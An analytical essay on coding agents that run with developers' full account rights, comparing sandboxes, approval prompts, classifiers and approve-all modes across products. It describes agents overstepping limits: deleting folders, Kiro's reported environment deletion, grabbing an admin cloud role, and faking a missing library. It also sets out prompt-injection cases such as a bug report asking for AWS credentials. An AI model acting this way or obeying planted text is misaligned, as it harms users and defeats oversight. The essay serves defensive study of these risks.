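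### Typed tools and rules for commands

Some makers keep the shell but try to route as much work as possible through narrower, typed tools, which take separate inputs of specified kinds, such as a file path and replacement text. Barbaste and colleagues count 43 of these tools in Claude Code.

Typed tools make an agent's actions easier to check and display. The harness can show Maya the two lines that the agent wants to change, which is easier to judge than a shell command that rewrites the file. It can also catch some mistakes. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's own writing tool rejects a change if somebody else has edited the file since the model last read it, while a shell command simply overwrites the newer version. (The benefit may be small with a careful model. In 99 valid runs, the model always preserved the other person's edit, even where the harness had no check.)

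Makers of coding agents turned to the shell because narrow tools have drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain each tool, its description takes up space in the prompt, and the model can't easily combine it with others. An agent with only narrow tools may also be frustrating to use. Pi has an optional mode with tools for reading, searching and listing files but no bash, and Zechner tells readers, "You won't be happy with that though."

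The other part of this design is a set of rules for shell commands. In the Latent Space interview, Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager, explains that users can allow or block actions by matching patterns. Cherny recommends that anyone running the agent unattended allow specific commands, such as `git status`, instead of the whole shell. He is more cautious with bash than with file edits because one wrong command could delete everything.

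A simple pattern-matching rule that approves any line beginning with `git status` would also approve `git status; rm -r build`, which deletes a folder. A harness can avoid this by splitting the line into separate commands, as the shell would, and checking each one. Barbaste and colleagues list this kind of parsing among the recurring patterns in current harnesses. It works well for programs whose effects are clear from the command line. For example, Maya could let her agent run `git status` and `ls` without a prompt, and require one for `rm`, `curl` and anything the rules don't recognise.

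Parsing is much less informative for `pytest`, `npm test` or `make`. These commands name a program, but the project's own files determine what it does, and the agent may have just edited those files. In the runs by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness. If Maya's rules require her approval for each of these commands, she will face constant interruptions, but if they allow the commands automatically, the code runs with all her rights.

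Rules about commands therefore have the same gap as the `run_tests` tool, and only a limit on the process itself can close it. An agent can still use a shell under such a limit. Dan and colleagues' agents worked in containers that held the project but none of a developer's personal files, and they could connect only to the model's provider. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, still solved 99.4% of the tasks. But the containers took preparation, and a few agents that could not download a library made a fake one.

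## The coding agent as a pair programmer

A coding agent gets all of Maya's rights through inheritance and the shell, and the pair-programmer framing gives a reason to think it should have them. In pair programming, two developers work together at one computer. Under this framing, the agent is an extension of its user, working at her machine with her tools and in her name.

### From Copilot to the terminal

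The name "pair programmer" is older than coding agents. GitHub (2021) launched Copilot as "a new AI pair programmer that helps you write better code". Copilot suggested whole lines or functions while the developer typed, and she decided whether to keep them. The plug-in ran under her account, like the rest of her editor, but the model could only offer text. The name overstated Copilot's role, since a human pair programmer can also take the keyboard.

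Later tools edited files themselves. The documentation for one of them, the open-source tool Aider, still describes it as "AI pair programming in your terminal", although it can do much more than the earlier tools. By default, Aider also commits each edit, recording it in the history kept by the version-control program git.

In an October 2025 podcast interview, Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It*, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gave one of the clearest statements of the idea that an agent should be able to do whatever its user can: "Everything you can do, Claude Code can do." Wu thought the product worked well partly because it could use the whole command line, just as its user could. Wu was talking about ease of use, not security, when explaining why engineers and the model should share the same tools. In the same interview, Boris Cherny mentioned rules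 that stop the agent from reading particular files.

### The argument behind the name

Product pages tend to stop at the name, but the argument it implies goes roughly like this:

1. A partner who works at Maya's keyboard uses Maya's account.
2. The coding agent is such a partner.
3. So the agent needs no account of its own.

The first step is true of people. If Maya's colleague Tom sits down beside her and takes the keyboard, Maya stays logged in. But Tom has his own account and laptop, and his own name in the project's history. He borrows Maya's account for an hour because it is convenient. The comparison therefore supports only lending the agent her account for a session, which is weaker than the third step.

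Lending Tom the account is safe for four reasons. Maya is present and can stop him. He knows what they are trying to fix and has no reason to do anything else. He types at human speed, so she can follow what he does. Maya is answerable for the change they make together, and Tom for his own conduct if he deletes her payroll repository. Tom could open her cloud keys at any moment, but these conditions make that very unlikely, so nobody bothers with a technical barrier.

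### Presence and human speed

Suppose Maya asks her agent at six in the evening to move the web shop to a new version of its framework, then goes home. Runs this long are normal. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), Cherny describes a "dangerous mode" in which Claude Code accepts all its own changes. In this mode, the models of the time could work for 30 hours straight on some tasks. Cherny had visited companies where people walked around with Claude Code still running.

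At two in the morning, while Maya is asleep, the disk fills up and the agent makes room by deleting folders that look unimportant. Approval prompts would let her decide whether to allow the deletions, but they would also halt the work until she woke up, which defeats the purpose of an overnight run. Tom, as a human pair programmer, would have gone home too and left her unlocked laptop with her.

Ten agents running in parallel are hard for Maya to supervise even when she is at her desk. If each agent makes a tool call every 15 seconds, she has 40 a minute to follow. Cherny also runs agents in parallel, on a smaller scale. When he expects Claude to finish a task in one attempt, he turns on automatic acceptance and switches to another Claude instance. Maya's ten agents also share her user ID, so any of them can overwrite another's files or end its processes unless something restricts them.

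*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for supervising several agents, based on interviews with 14 people. In a controlled study, 16 participants completed more tickets with it, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. However, some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers increasingly acting as supervisors who set the direction of the work, track its progress and evaluate the result. Supervising is still a form of control, but a looser one than sitting beside someone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this oversight as a coordinated set of ad hoc practices that developers are still working out.

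### Shared intent

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared human pairs with developers working alongside an AI tool. They gave 19 computer science students 45 minutes to complete a small password manager. Six pairs worked without AI, and seven students worked alone with Copilot while thinking aloud. The researchers counted 35 attempts to fill a gap in knowledge per session in the human pairs and 18 with Copilot.

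Exchanges with Copilot ended with the user accepting a contribution on trust, without fully understanding it, more than twice as often as exchanges within human pairs. Human pairs got sidetracked in about one in eight exchanges, which almost never happened with Copilot. The experiment was small and used an autocomplete tool that could not easily answer questions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. But accepting work on trust is riskier with an agent. A student who accepts a doubtful suggestion can still inspect it before running it, whereas an agent without approval prompts has often run the command before anyone reads it.

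Developers don't regard agents as clearly worse partners. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked about "togetherness", meaning how well each partner understands the other's view of the product, the goal and the process. Among 140 agent users who had paired with both agents and people, about as many had reached their best togetherness with an agent as with a person, leaving aside those who rated the two equally. The sample came from personal contacts and LinkedIn groups and was mostly German, so the exact proportions mean little, but the result suggests that the partnership feels real to many of these developers.

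A feeling of shared intent doesn't protect the developer when a third party joins in. Suppose Maya's shop is open source and she asks the agent to look into a bug that a stranger has reported. The report includes a paragraph telling coding agents to attach the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` to their reply. Tom would probably laugh at that paragraph. People do fall for planted messages, as phishing shows, but Tom doesn't normally get his idea of what he and Maya are doing from the bug report. The agent partly does, which is why prompt injection works. If the agent follows the paragraph, the stranger is in effect acting with Maya's user rights.

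### The developer's name on the work

Git records an author for every commit, using the name in the developer's settings unless a program supplies another. When an agent runs `git commit` on Maya's laptop, the commit therefore normally lists Maya as its author. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that commits made with OpenAI's Codex looked exactly like human work until early 2026, when Codex gained a setting that credits the agent in a `Co-authored-by` line.

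That line also comes from pair programming. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* introduced support for it so that people who wrote code together could share the credit. An unofficial Apache draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, still defines a co-author as "another person who contributed meaningfully to the work".

Aider attributes changes more precisely. According to Aider's *Git integration*, it adds "(aider)" to the author's name when it wrote the change, and only to the committer's name when it commits edits the developer had already made. But by default it skips pre-commit hooks, the checks a project runs before accepting a commit, so a change with Maya's name on it may have missed a check that her own commits have to pass.

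Attribution lines help an investigator, but they cover only commits. If the agent deletes a folder or posts a comment through `gh`, the operating system or GitHub treats the action as Maya's.

Even so, agent users and non-users in the survey by Ververs and colleagues agreed almost unanimously that developers must answer for their agents' mistakes. The researchers had earlier studied the writings of four experienced early adopters, who all held the same view. Armin Ronacher held that developers remain responsible for their code no matter how much of it an AI writes. Mitchell Hashimoto exercised that responsibility by having a human make the final judgment before shipping.

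This works well for code because a commit can wait for review, but a shell command takes effect immediately. Maya can take full responsibility for the final version of her web shop without having had any chance to prevent a deletion at two in the morning. She is answerable for a command she did not choose, and the program that ran it cannot be disciplined or sued, as a human partner at the keyboard could be.

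### The Kiro dispute

Amazon has had to argue publicly about this kind of responsibility. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

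According to the report, as described in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people. But Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions. This engineer had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees, so Kiro could push the change without anyone's approval. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* describes the arrangement similarly.

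Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed misconfigured access controls, and a spokesperson gave The Stack a fuller explanation.

| Point | Reported by the *Financial Times* | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening | User error, from a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | Two people normally approve changes, but nobody had to approve this one | Kiro asks for authorization by default, and users configure what it can do |
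| Scale | A 13-hour interruption | One service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Second incident | AI tools were involved in another recent disruption | No second event affected AWS; a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

The two accounts are closer than the headlines make them seem. In both, the trouble came from an engineer's permissions, and the agent did not break through an access control. Amazon did not say in its rebuttal whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the sources for that claim are anonymous, so it remains unconfirmed.

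The spokesperson called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". If the newspaper's sources are right, it was both, since the agent decided to make the deletion and its broad role allowed it. Amazon has a fair point that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But people often have more permissions than they use, and companies rely on their judgment not to use the rest. An agent that is treated as part of the operator gets those unused permissions too, and its judgment may differ from the operator's.

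Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This puts a second person back into the process, although The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools and that the cause of that outage was unrelated to AI. It conceded that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

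### The agent as a colleague or contractor

A company usually gives a contractor an account with access to the repositories they need, rather than an employee's unlocked laptop, and somebody reviews their work. Some coding agents work more like contractors. The hosts of the Latent Space podcast use the term "teammate agents" for products such as Devin and Cosine, which take a task and return a pull request, a set of proposed changes for others to review.

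Cloud agents of this kind have their own workspace on a remote machine. Maya's browser profile and payroll repository aren't there unless somebody copies them. Alpert expected most coding agents to move in this direction, and thought companies would do better to give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the person who started them. Moving an agent to the cloud doesn't automatically give it separate credentials. If Maya gives a cloud agent her own GitHub token, it can still do whatever that token allows, in her name.

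The history suggests that the "pair programmer" label mostly didn't lead makers to build agents that share the user's account. By 2021, the label was in use for a tool that couldn't run anything. Cherny told Every that Claude Code's form "was not intentional at all", and that he built the prototype in a terminal so he wouldn't have to design an interface. The agent had the user's rights because it ran in the terminal. Cloud agents also have a practical origin, since a run that lasts for days needs a computer that stays on. Claude Code now runs under the same name both on laptops and in virtual machines.

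The framing probably matters more later, when people decide how much access an existing agent should have. If the reports about Kiro are accurate, treating it as an extension of the operator determined who had to approve its changes. This is only one disputed case, but it shows how people can base an access policy on a description of the agent.

Developers seem to want more than one kind of working relationship with an agent. When Ververs and colleagues asked people how they would like to work with one, most of the answers divided the work into steps for the human, the agent, or both together. Maya might plan a change with the agent as a partner, then leave it to carry out the plan as a contractor. It has the same rights on her laptop in both roles. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use agents, found that before giving agents more autonomy, developers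 wanted them to be reliable, and also bounded, observable and reversible. Those are reasonable requirements for a contractor, but full user rights set no limits on the agent beyond those on the developer's own account.

### One accountable person and no new identity

Defenders of the pair-programmer framing can reply that it keeps responsibility simple. When an agent acts as Maya, everyone knows whom to ask about the result. If the agent had its own identity, she might be tempted to blame it, even though it can't be held responsible. Somebody would also have to create an account for every agent, decide what each may do, protect its credentials and remember to delete the account. A developer with one laptop would gain little from this work.

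Maya is responsible for the agent's work, but that doesn't require giving it all her rights, just as a manager can answer for a contractor's work without giving the contractor keys to every office. Holding her responsible also depends on a record of what happened, which is less useful when her actions and the agent's look the same. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 69% of agent users thought that designing environments, sandboxes and safety boundaries was mainly or entirely a human job. By default, the agent has full access until somebody sets up those protections.

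The administrative work is a better objection to separate accounts, at least for individuals, but a much weaker objection to limiting the agent's authority, because a sandbox can do that without a new account. When Codex runs a sandboxed command on Maya's laptop, the command still has her user ID and she is still responsible for it, but by default it can't use the network or write files outside the workspace.

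## What current agents may do before any setting is changed

The phrase "full user rights by default" covers three settings: the account the agent runs under, whether the harness asks the user before it acts, and whether the operating system restricts the agent's commands more than the account does. A maker can change any one of these without changing the others. In 2026, several makers changed how their agents ask for approval, so older descriptions of the defaults are often wrong.

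### Account, approval and confinement

Suppose Maya's agent runs `pytest`, and the project's tests end by running a clean-up script. Because of a wrong path, the script tries to delete `~/payroll` instead of a temporary folder.

| Account | Approval prompt | Operating-system sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | Yes | None | Maya sees `pytest`, approves it and loses the folder |
| Maya's | No | None | Maya loses the folder without seeing a prompt |
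| Maya's | Yes | Allows writing only in `~/shop` | Maya approves `pytest`, and the kernel blocks the deletion |
| Maya's | No | Allows writing only in `~/shop` | The kernel blocks the deletion |
| A separate account with access only to `~/shop` | No | None | The kernel's ordinary file check blocks the deletion |

Maya's approval doesn't affect the result, because she can't learn anything about the clean-up script from the word `pytest`. The sandbox and the separate account both protect the folder, whether or not anyone asks for her approval.

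Users can already combine the settings in unusual ways. For automated jobs, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a combination in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, an enabled sandbox in the VS Code editor still limits terminal commands after the user has allowed every tool call.

In some products, the settings affect one another. In Codex, a command that stays within the sandbox's limits runs without a prompt, and Maya gets a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond them. In Claude Code, the agent can by default retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation warns that this retry can run without a prompt if the user has turned prompts off, unless she has also chosen a strict sandbox setting that prevents the retry.

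### Eleven harnesses in July 2026

Barbaste and colleagues looked for both kinds of protection in the source code of the eleven harnesses they studied. Most of the versions date from July 2026, but the Claude Code source is from March.

| Harness | Confinement of commands | Checks before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Rules, a model as reviewer, prompts |
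| Gemini CLI | Sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Prompts in the default mode |
| Claude Code | Opt-in sandbox | Rules, a classifier, prompts |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Risk ratings, with a choice of when to confirm |
| mini-SWE-agent | Choice of containers or a Linux sandbox | None unless the user turns on confirmation |
| Hermes | None on the user's own machine; containers or remote machines as alternatives | Patterns that match dangerous commands |
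| Mistral Vibe | None | Permissions for each tool, prompts |
| OpenCode | None | Few, since it allows most actions inside the project |
| Aider | None | Interactive confirmation |
| Pi | None, by design | None for its built-in tools |
| OpenClaw | None | Approval for some browser and plug-in actions |

The middle column lists what each program includes, though not all of it is on by default. Codex does apply its sandbox automatically in its default mode. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits also cover programs that the agent's commands start, such as git, package managers and test runners.

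Barbaste and colleagues conclude that confinement is a choice and not a result of a harness's size. Building a sandbox takes several thousand lines of code, and in the study's April edition the two largest programs were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. The July edition added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, and neither has a sandbox of its own. Hermes's makers put their effort into scanning for planted instructions, and OpenCode's into analysing shell commands.

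OpenCode parses each command, works out which files some common programs will touch, and asks before the agent goes outside the project or reads a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. Maya would get a prompt if the agent tried to move a file out of `~/payroll`, but not if it ran `pytest`, so the faulty clean-up script would delete the folder.

Pi's makers defend its lack of a sandbox by arguing that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They leave users to add isolation through extensions. They have a point that a partial sandbox can create false confidence, and so can approval prompts. But a developer who installs Pi and adds nothing gets an agent that can use all her rights without asking for approval.

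Parts of the table are already out of date. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026 and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, which is closed-source. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents, has an optional sandbox that is off by default.

### Defaults in December 2026

Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command unless the user changed the settings. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. It is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

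In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the workspace without review, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier allows the agent to install libraries that the project already lists and to push code to the project's own repository. It blocks actions such as running a script straight from the internet, sending sensitive data elsewhere, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

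Reading outside the workspace gets a lighter check. The first time the agent uses a file tool to read a path such as `~/payroll`, Claude Code asks Maya for permission. If she chooses to keep allowing such reads, it doesn't ask again.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar change slightly earlier. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates its Auto-review mode, the recommended default, to 29 May 2026. A week before, Cursor had retired its Ask Every Time mode for new users. Auto-review runs shell commands in a sandbox where it can. If a command needs more access, Auto-review sends it to a classifier. Sandboxed commands can connect only to approved sites, which by default include GitHub, Google and the main package registries.

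Copilot in VS Code still relies on the user to approve risky commands. Its default level, Manual permissions, runs common read-only commands automatically and asks about risky ones such as `rm`. A sandbox for Copilot's commands has existed only since 2026, and GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June. Users of Copilot's command-line version turn it on with `/sandbox enable`, according to GitHub's documentation, and the separate Copilot app normally leaves it off. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* points out that commands in the VS Code sandbox can still use the network unless the user restricts that too.

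Copilot has a much looser default when VS Code runs it in a git worktree, a second copy of the project's files that keeps the agent's changes separate from the developer's. These sessions always use Allow all, which has no approval prompts. The worktree doesn't stop a command from opening `~/payroll` or connecting to a server. Unless the developer has enabled the sandbox, the agent can use her full rights without her approval.

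The next table shows what would happen to an unfamiliar command, such as a new test script, under each product's usual starting settings.

| Product | Who reviews the command | Can it change `~/payroll`? | Can it use the network? | Can it read `~/payroll`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Nobody, if it stays within the sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Cursor, with the command in its sandbox | Nobody, if it stays within the sandbox | No | Approved sites only | Yes |
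| Claude Code, without its sandbox | Classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in VS Code, without its sandbox | Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pi | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five harnesses run under Maya's account when she starts them on her laptop. In the last three rows, a running command also has all her rights, as it does in Aider, OpenCode and Mistral Vibe. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes agent profiles, trusted folders and permissions for each tool, which control what the agent may run or load but don't limit a program it has already started.

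By default, sandboxed commands in Codex and Cursor run without the developer's full user rights, but they can still read most of the files the developer can. A sandboxed command in Codex could print a file from `~/payroll`, and the text would reach the model's provider with the next prompt. Users can restrict this access in both products. Codex lets them make chosen files unreadable, and Cursor added a setting in October 2026 that makes the agent ask before reading outside the workspace.

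Cloud agents are a separate case because they do not run on the developer's laptop. Before the agent starts work, Codex's cloud version also removes any secrets the user has configured.

### The reasoning behind approval prompts

Claude Code's first default made full user rights more acceptable by asking the user to approve each risky step. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, at launch it allowed reads but asked before writes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and know what `rm -rf` does.

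With prompts, nobody has to list in advance what "fix the failing test" will require. Maya decides about each action when it comes up, and her own sense of what she meant to authorize is more accurate than any rule. This works only if she reads the prompts and can tell from them what will happen.

Within weeks of the launch, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each prompt as the prompts piled up. Anthropic found in its usage data that users approved about 93% of prompts, and later gave a figure of 97%.

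Neither percentage shows by itself that people had stopped paying attention. Suppose Maya gets 1,000 prompts, five of them for dangerous commands. She would approve 99.5% if she studied every prompt and rejected only those five, and 100% if she approved everything without reading. An approval rate of 93% is compatible with careful reading, careless clicking or a mixture. Some of the rejections may also have had nothing to do with danger, as when a developer rejects a safe command because she wants the agent to try a different approach.

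Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. So they don't approve everything the agent proposes. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much attention they pay.

### Testing whether people notice a dangerous command

In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

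The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so a person checking those 116 would have stopped very few more.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could arise because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. More surprisingly, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses.

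The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at risk, and Maya might look harder at a command that could delete her work. The experiment also came from a company that was about to make the winning method its default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and real users could catch three times as large a share and still miss most of them.

Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may be watching the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step, which would make sense if they know what the agent usually does. But Anthropic's figures don't show why they interrupt. A developer may stop the agent because it is editing the wrong function, which is useful but has little to do with protecting her files.

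Unlike an approval prompt, an interruption can also come too late. Maya can stop a long refactoring and undo the edits, but a command that deletes a folder will probably finish before she can press a key.

### Automatic review

In the experiment, auto mode's classifier had the same success rate however long the session had lasted. Anthropic has also reported that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen. These are actions that go beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved, such as deleting files to make a task easier.

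The 83% figure measures the classifier, not how attentive people are. The classifier misses the other 17% of overeager actions, and those go ahead. If Maya's agent attempted 12 such actions in a year and the rate held for her work, about two would get past the classifier, and without a sandbox each would run with her full rights.

A classifier can also achieve a high detection rate by blocking too much. If it rejected every command, it would catch every dangerous one. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. That doesn't suggest constant interruption, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

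Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are much higher than the rate in ordinary work. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

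Outside tests of the classifier have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But with the classifier switched off, only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a bigger difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

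Classifiers also differ in what they can see. Claude Code's own requests to the classifier include the user's messages and most of the agent's actions but leave out the results of tool calls, so instructions planted in a web page or file can't influence the classifier directly. But the classifier may not see a script that a colleague added to the project, even if the next command will run it. Cursor's classifier can open and read such a script, which gives it more information but also exposes it to whatever the script's author wrote.

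Both companies acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. That is sensible, although the experiment gives little reason to think a quick look at a prompt is enough.

### Approve-all mode

Some users turn off review altogether. In Claude Code, they do this with the `bypassPermissions` setting or the equivalent flag, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A developer can then start a large task and walk away. Anthropic conceded that the old default's frequent prompts made this impossible.

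Approve-all modes turn off different protections in different products. Codex's `--yolo` flag turns off both the sandbox and the prompts, and Cursor's Run Everything mode has neither a sandbox nor a classifier. VS Code's Allow all turns off only the prompts. Codex users can get a similar result by setting approvals to "never", which leaves the sandbox in place. A developer who only wants to stop the prompts may therefore also lose the sandbox, a much stronger protection, if she picks the wrong option.

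Anthropic has published several figures on how common this is in Claude Code:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in approve-all mode.
- 62% of users have either used approve-all mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands by June 2026.

None of these figures measures the share of developers who run an agent in approve-all mode on an unprotected laptop. The first counts sessions, and one user can start many. The 62% includes people who may have turned off prompts only for a harmless command. Some approve-all sessions probably run inside containers, as Anthropic advises. The figures also cover a single product, and at least some of them predate the switch to auto mode, which may have drawn people away from approve-all mode.

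Rules that users write can amount to approve-all mode. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command starting with `python`. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those who have written rules. Since a Python program can delete files, connect to servers and start other programs, the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

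A few checks remain in approve-all mode. Hermes always refuses commands that match any of twelve patterns, including one for deleting the whole disk, and it locks the approve-all setting at startup so that planted text can't switch it on later. Claude Code still asks before it runs an `rm` command that it recognizes as aimed at the home folder or another critical location. If nobody answers within two minutes, it denies the command. Users can turn this check off by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

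Frequent prompts can leave a developer with less protection than she started with. If she finds them unbearable and turns them off, an agent without a sandbox still has all her user rights but loses its main safeguard. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic had earlier responded by adding the sandbox, which reduced prompts by 84%.

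### What an approval covers

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines which resources the process can access when it runs.

Saved approvals mean Maya allows even more that she hasn't read. If she tells Copilot always to allow `npm run build`, the approval lasts after a restart and covers the same command with different arguments. It still applies if changes to the project's files alter what the command does. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because an obfuscated command can get past the rules.

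Prompts also can't prevent anything that happens before they appear. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a startup command in a repository, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before processing the project's settings.

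Reviewing each action can still catch problems that a sandbox would miss. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud provider would probably have let the request through.

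## The argument that broad access makes agents useful

An agent with more access can finish more tasks. This is the main practical reason for leaving it with all of the developer's rights, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can predict which files, programs and servers a programming task will need.
2. An agent does better work if it can run its code and check the result.
3. Every restriction blocks some task that the developer could have done.
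4. The agent should therefore have whatever access the developer has.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It holds that coding agents "have limited usefulness" without access to the user's files, shell and network. In its own chat product, claude.ai, for example, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's files. Very little can go wrong, but Anthropic thinks this isolation also greatly limits what Claude can do. Anthropic doesn't accept the fourth step, though. It concludes that agent makers must find a way to grant the access safely, and it went on to build a sandbox.

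The first premise holds for Maya's failing test, since nobody knows what the fix will need until the agent has read the error. For outside services, Anthropic's guide to best practices recommends command-line tools such as `gh` and `aws`, which usually act through the developer's own logins. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post, describes a developer who goes further, letting agents use the SSH configuration on a personal machine to deploy small websites. The agents work out copying and database commands that the developer sometimes used to look up. After months of use, the developer calls the practice "great" and "dangerous", having had two bad incidents, including a deleted backup.

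### The productivity of approve-all mode

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, called approve-all mode "key to getting the most productive results". Coding agents often solve a problem by trying many possible solutions, and waiting for a developer to approve nearly every command slows this down badly. Willison's examples include upgrading a project's libraries and testing whether a new index speeds up a database query. These tasks take many tedious attempts, but it is easy to tell when one has worked.

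A few weeks later, Willison (2025) wrote in *Living dangerously with Claude* that approve-all mode feels like "a completely different product". He had used it to complete three side projects in 48 hours. In one, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run on unfamiliar hardware. Willison had breakfast while it worked and sent three further prompts.

That project ran in a fresh container, and the other two started in Anthropic's cloud, although Willison later continued one of them on his laptop. He got most of the benefit by removing the approval prompts, while the agent had no access to his personal files. His experience is therefore good evidence for letting an agent work without interruption, but weak evidence for giving it access to everything on a laptop. He recommends approve-all mode only in a sandbox and has since explored new ways to build one (Willison, 2026).

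Willison also gave an agent limited access for a task that needed a login. He wanted Claude Code to deploy test versions of an application to Fly.io, a hosting company, and measure how quickly they started. He created a separate organisation on Fly.io with a budget of $5, and gave the agent a key that worked only within that organisation.

### Does running the code help?

Anthropic's guide advises developers to give Claude a check it can run, such as a test suite. Claude can then keep trying until the check passes, rather than relying on the developer to notice every mistake. Anthropic says this lets the developer leave the session unattended.

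In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much running code helps agents fix bugs. They gave three agents the same 200 bugs from SWE-bench, with different limits on running code. In the most restricted runs, the prompt prohibited the agent from running the project's tests or scripts, and the libraries the project needed were missing. The agent could still search and read files through the shell.

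Claude Code fixed 127 bugs under this restriction and 131 without it, while Codex fixed 147 and 148. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the restriction cut Claude Code's token use by more than half. Lin and colleagues found that the agents often got the fix right in one edit, so a test only confirmed it. When an agent failed both with and without the restriction, its own tests had often been misleading. They had passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex.

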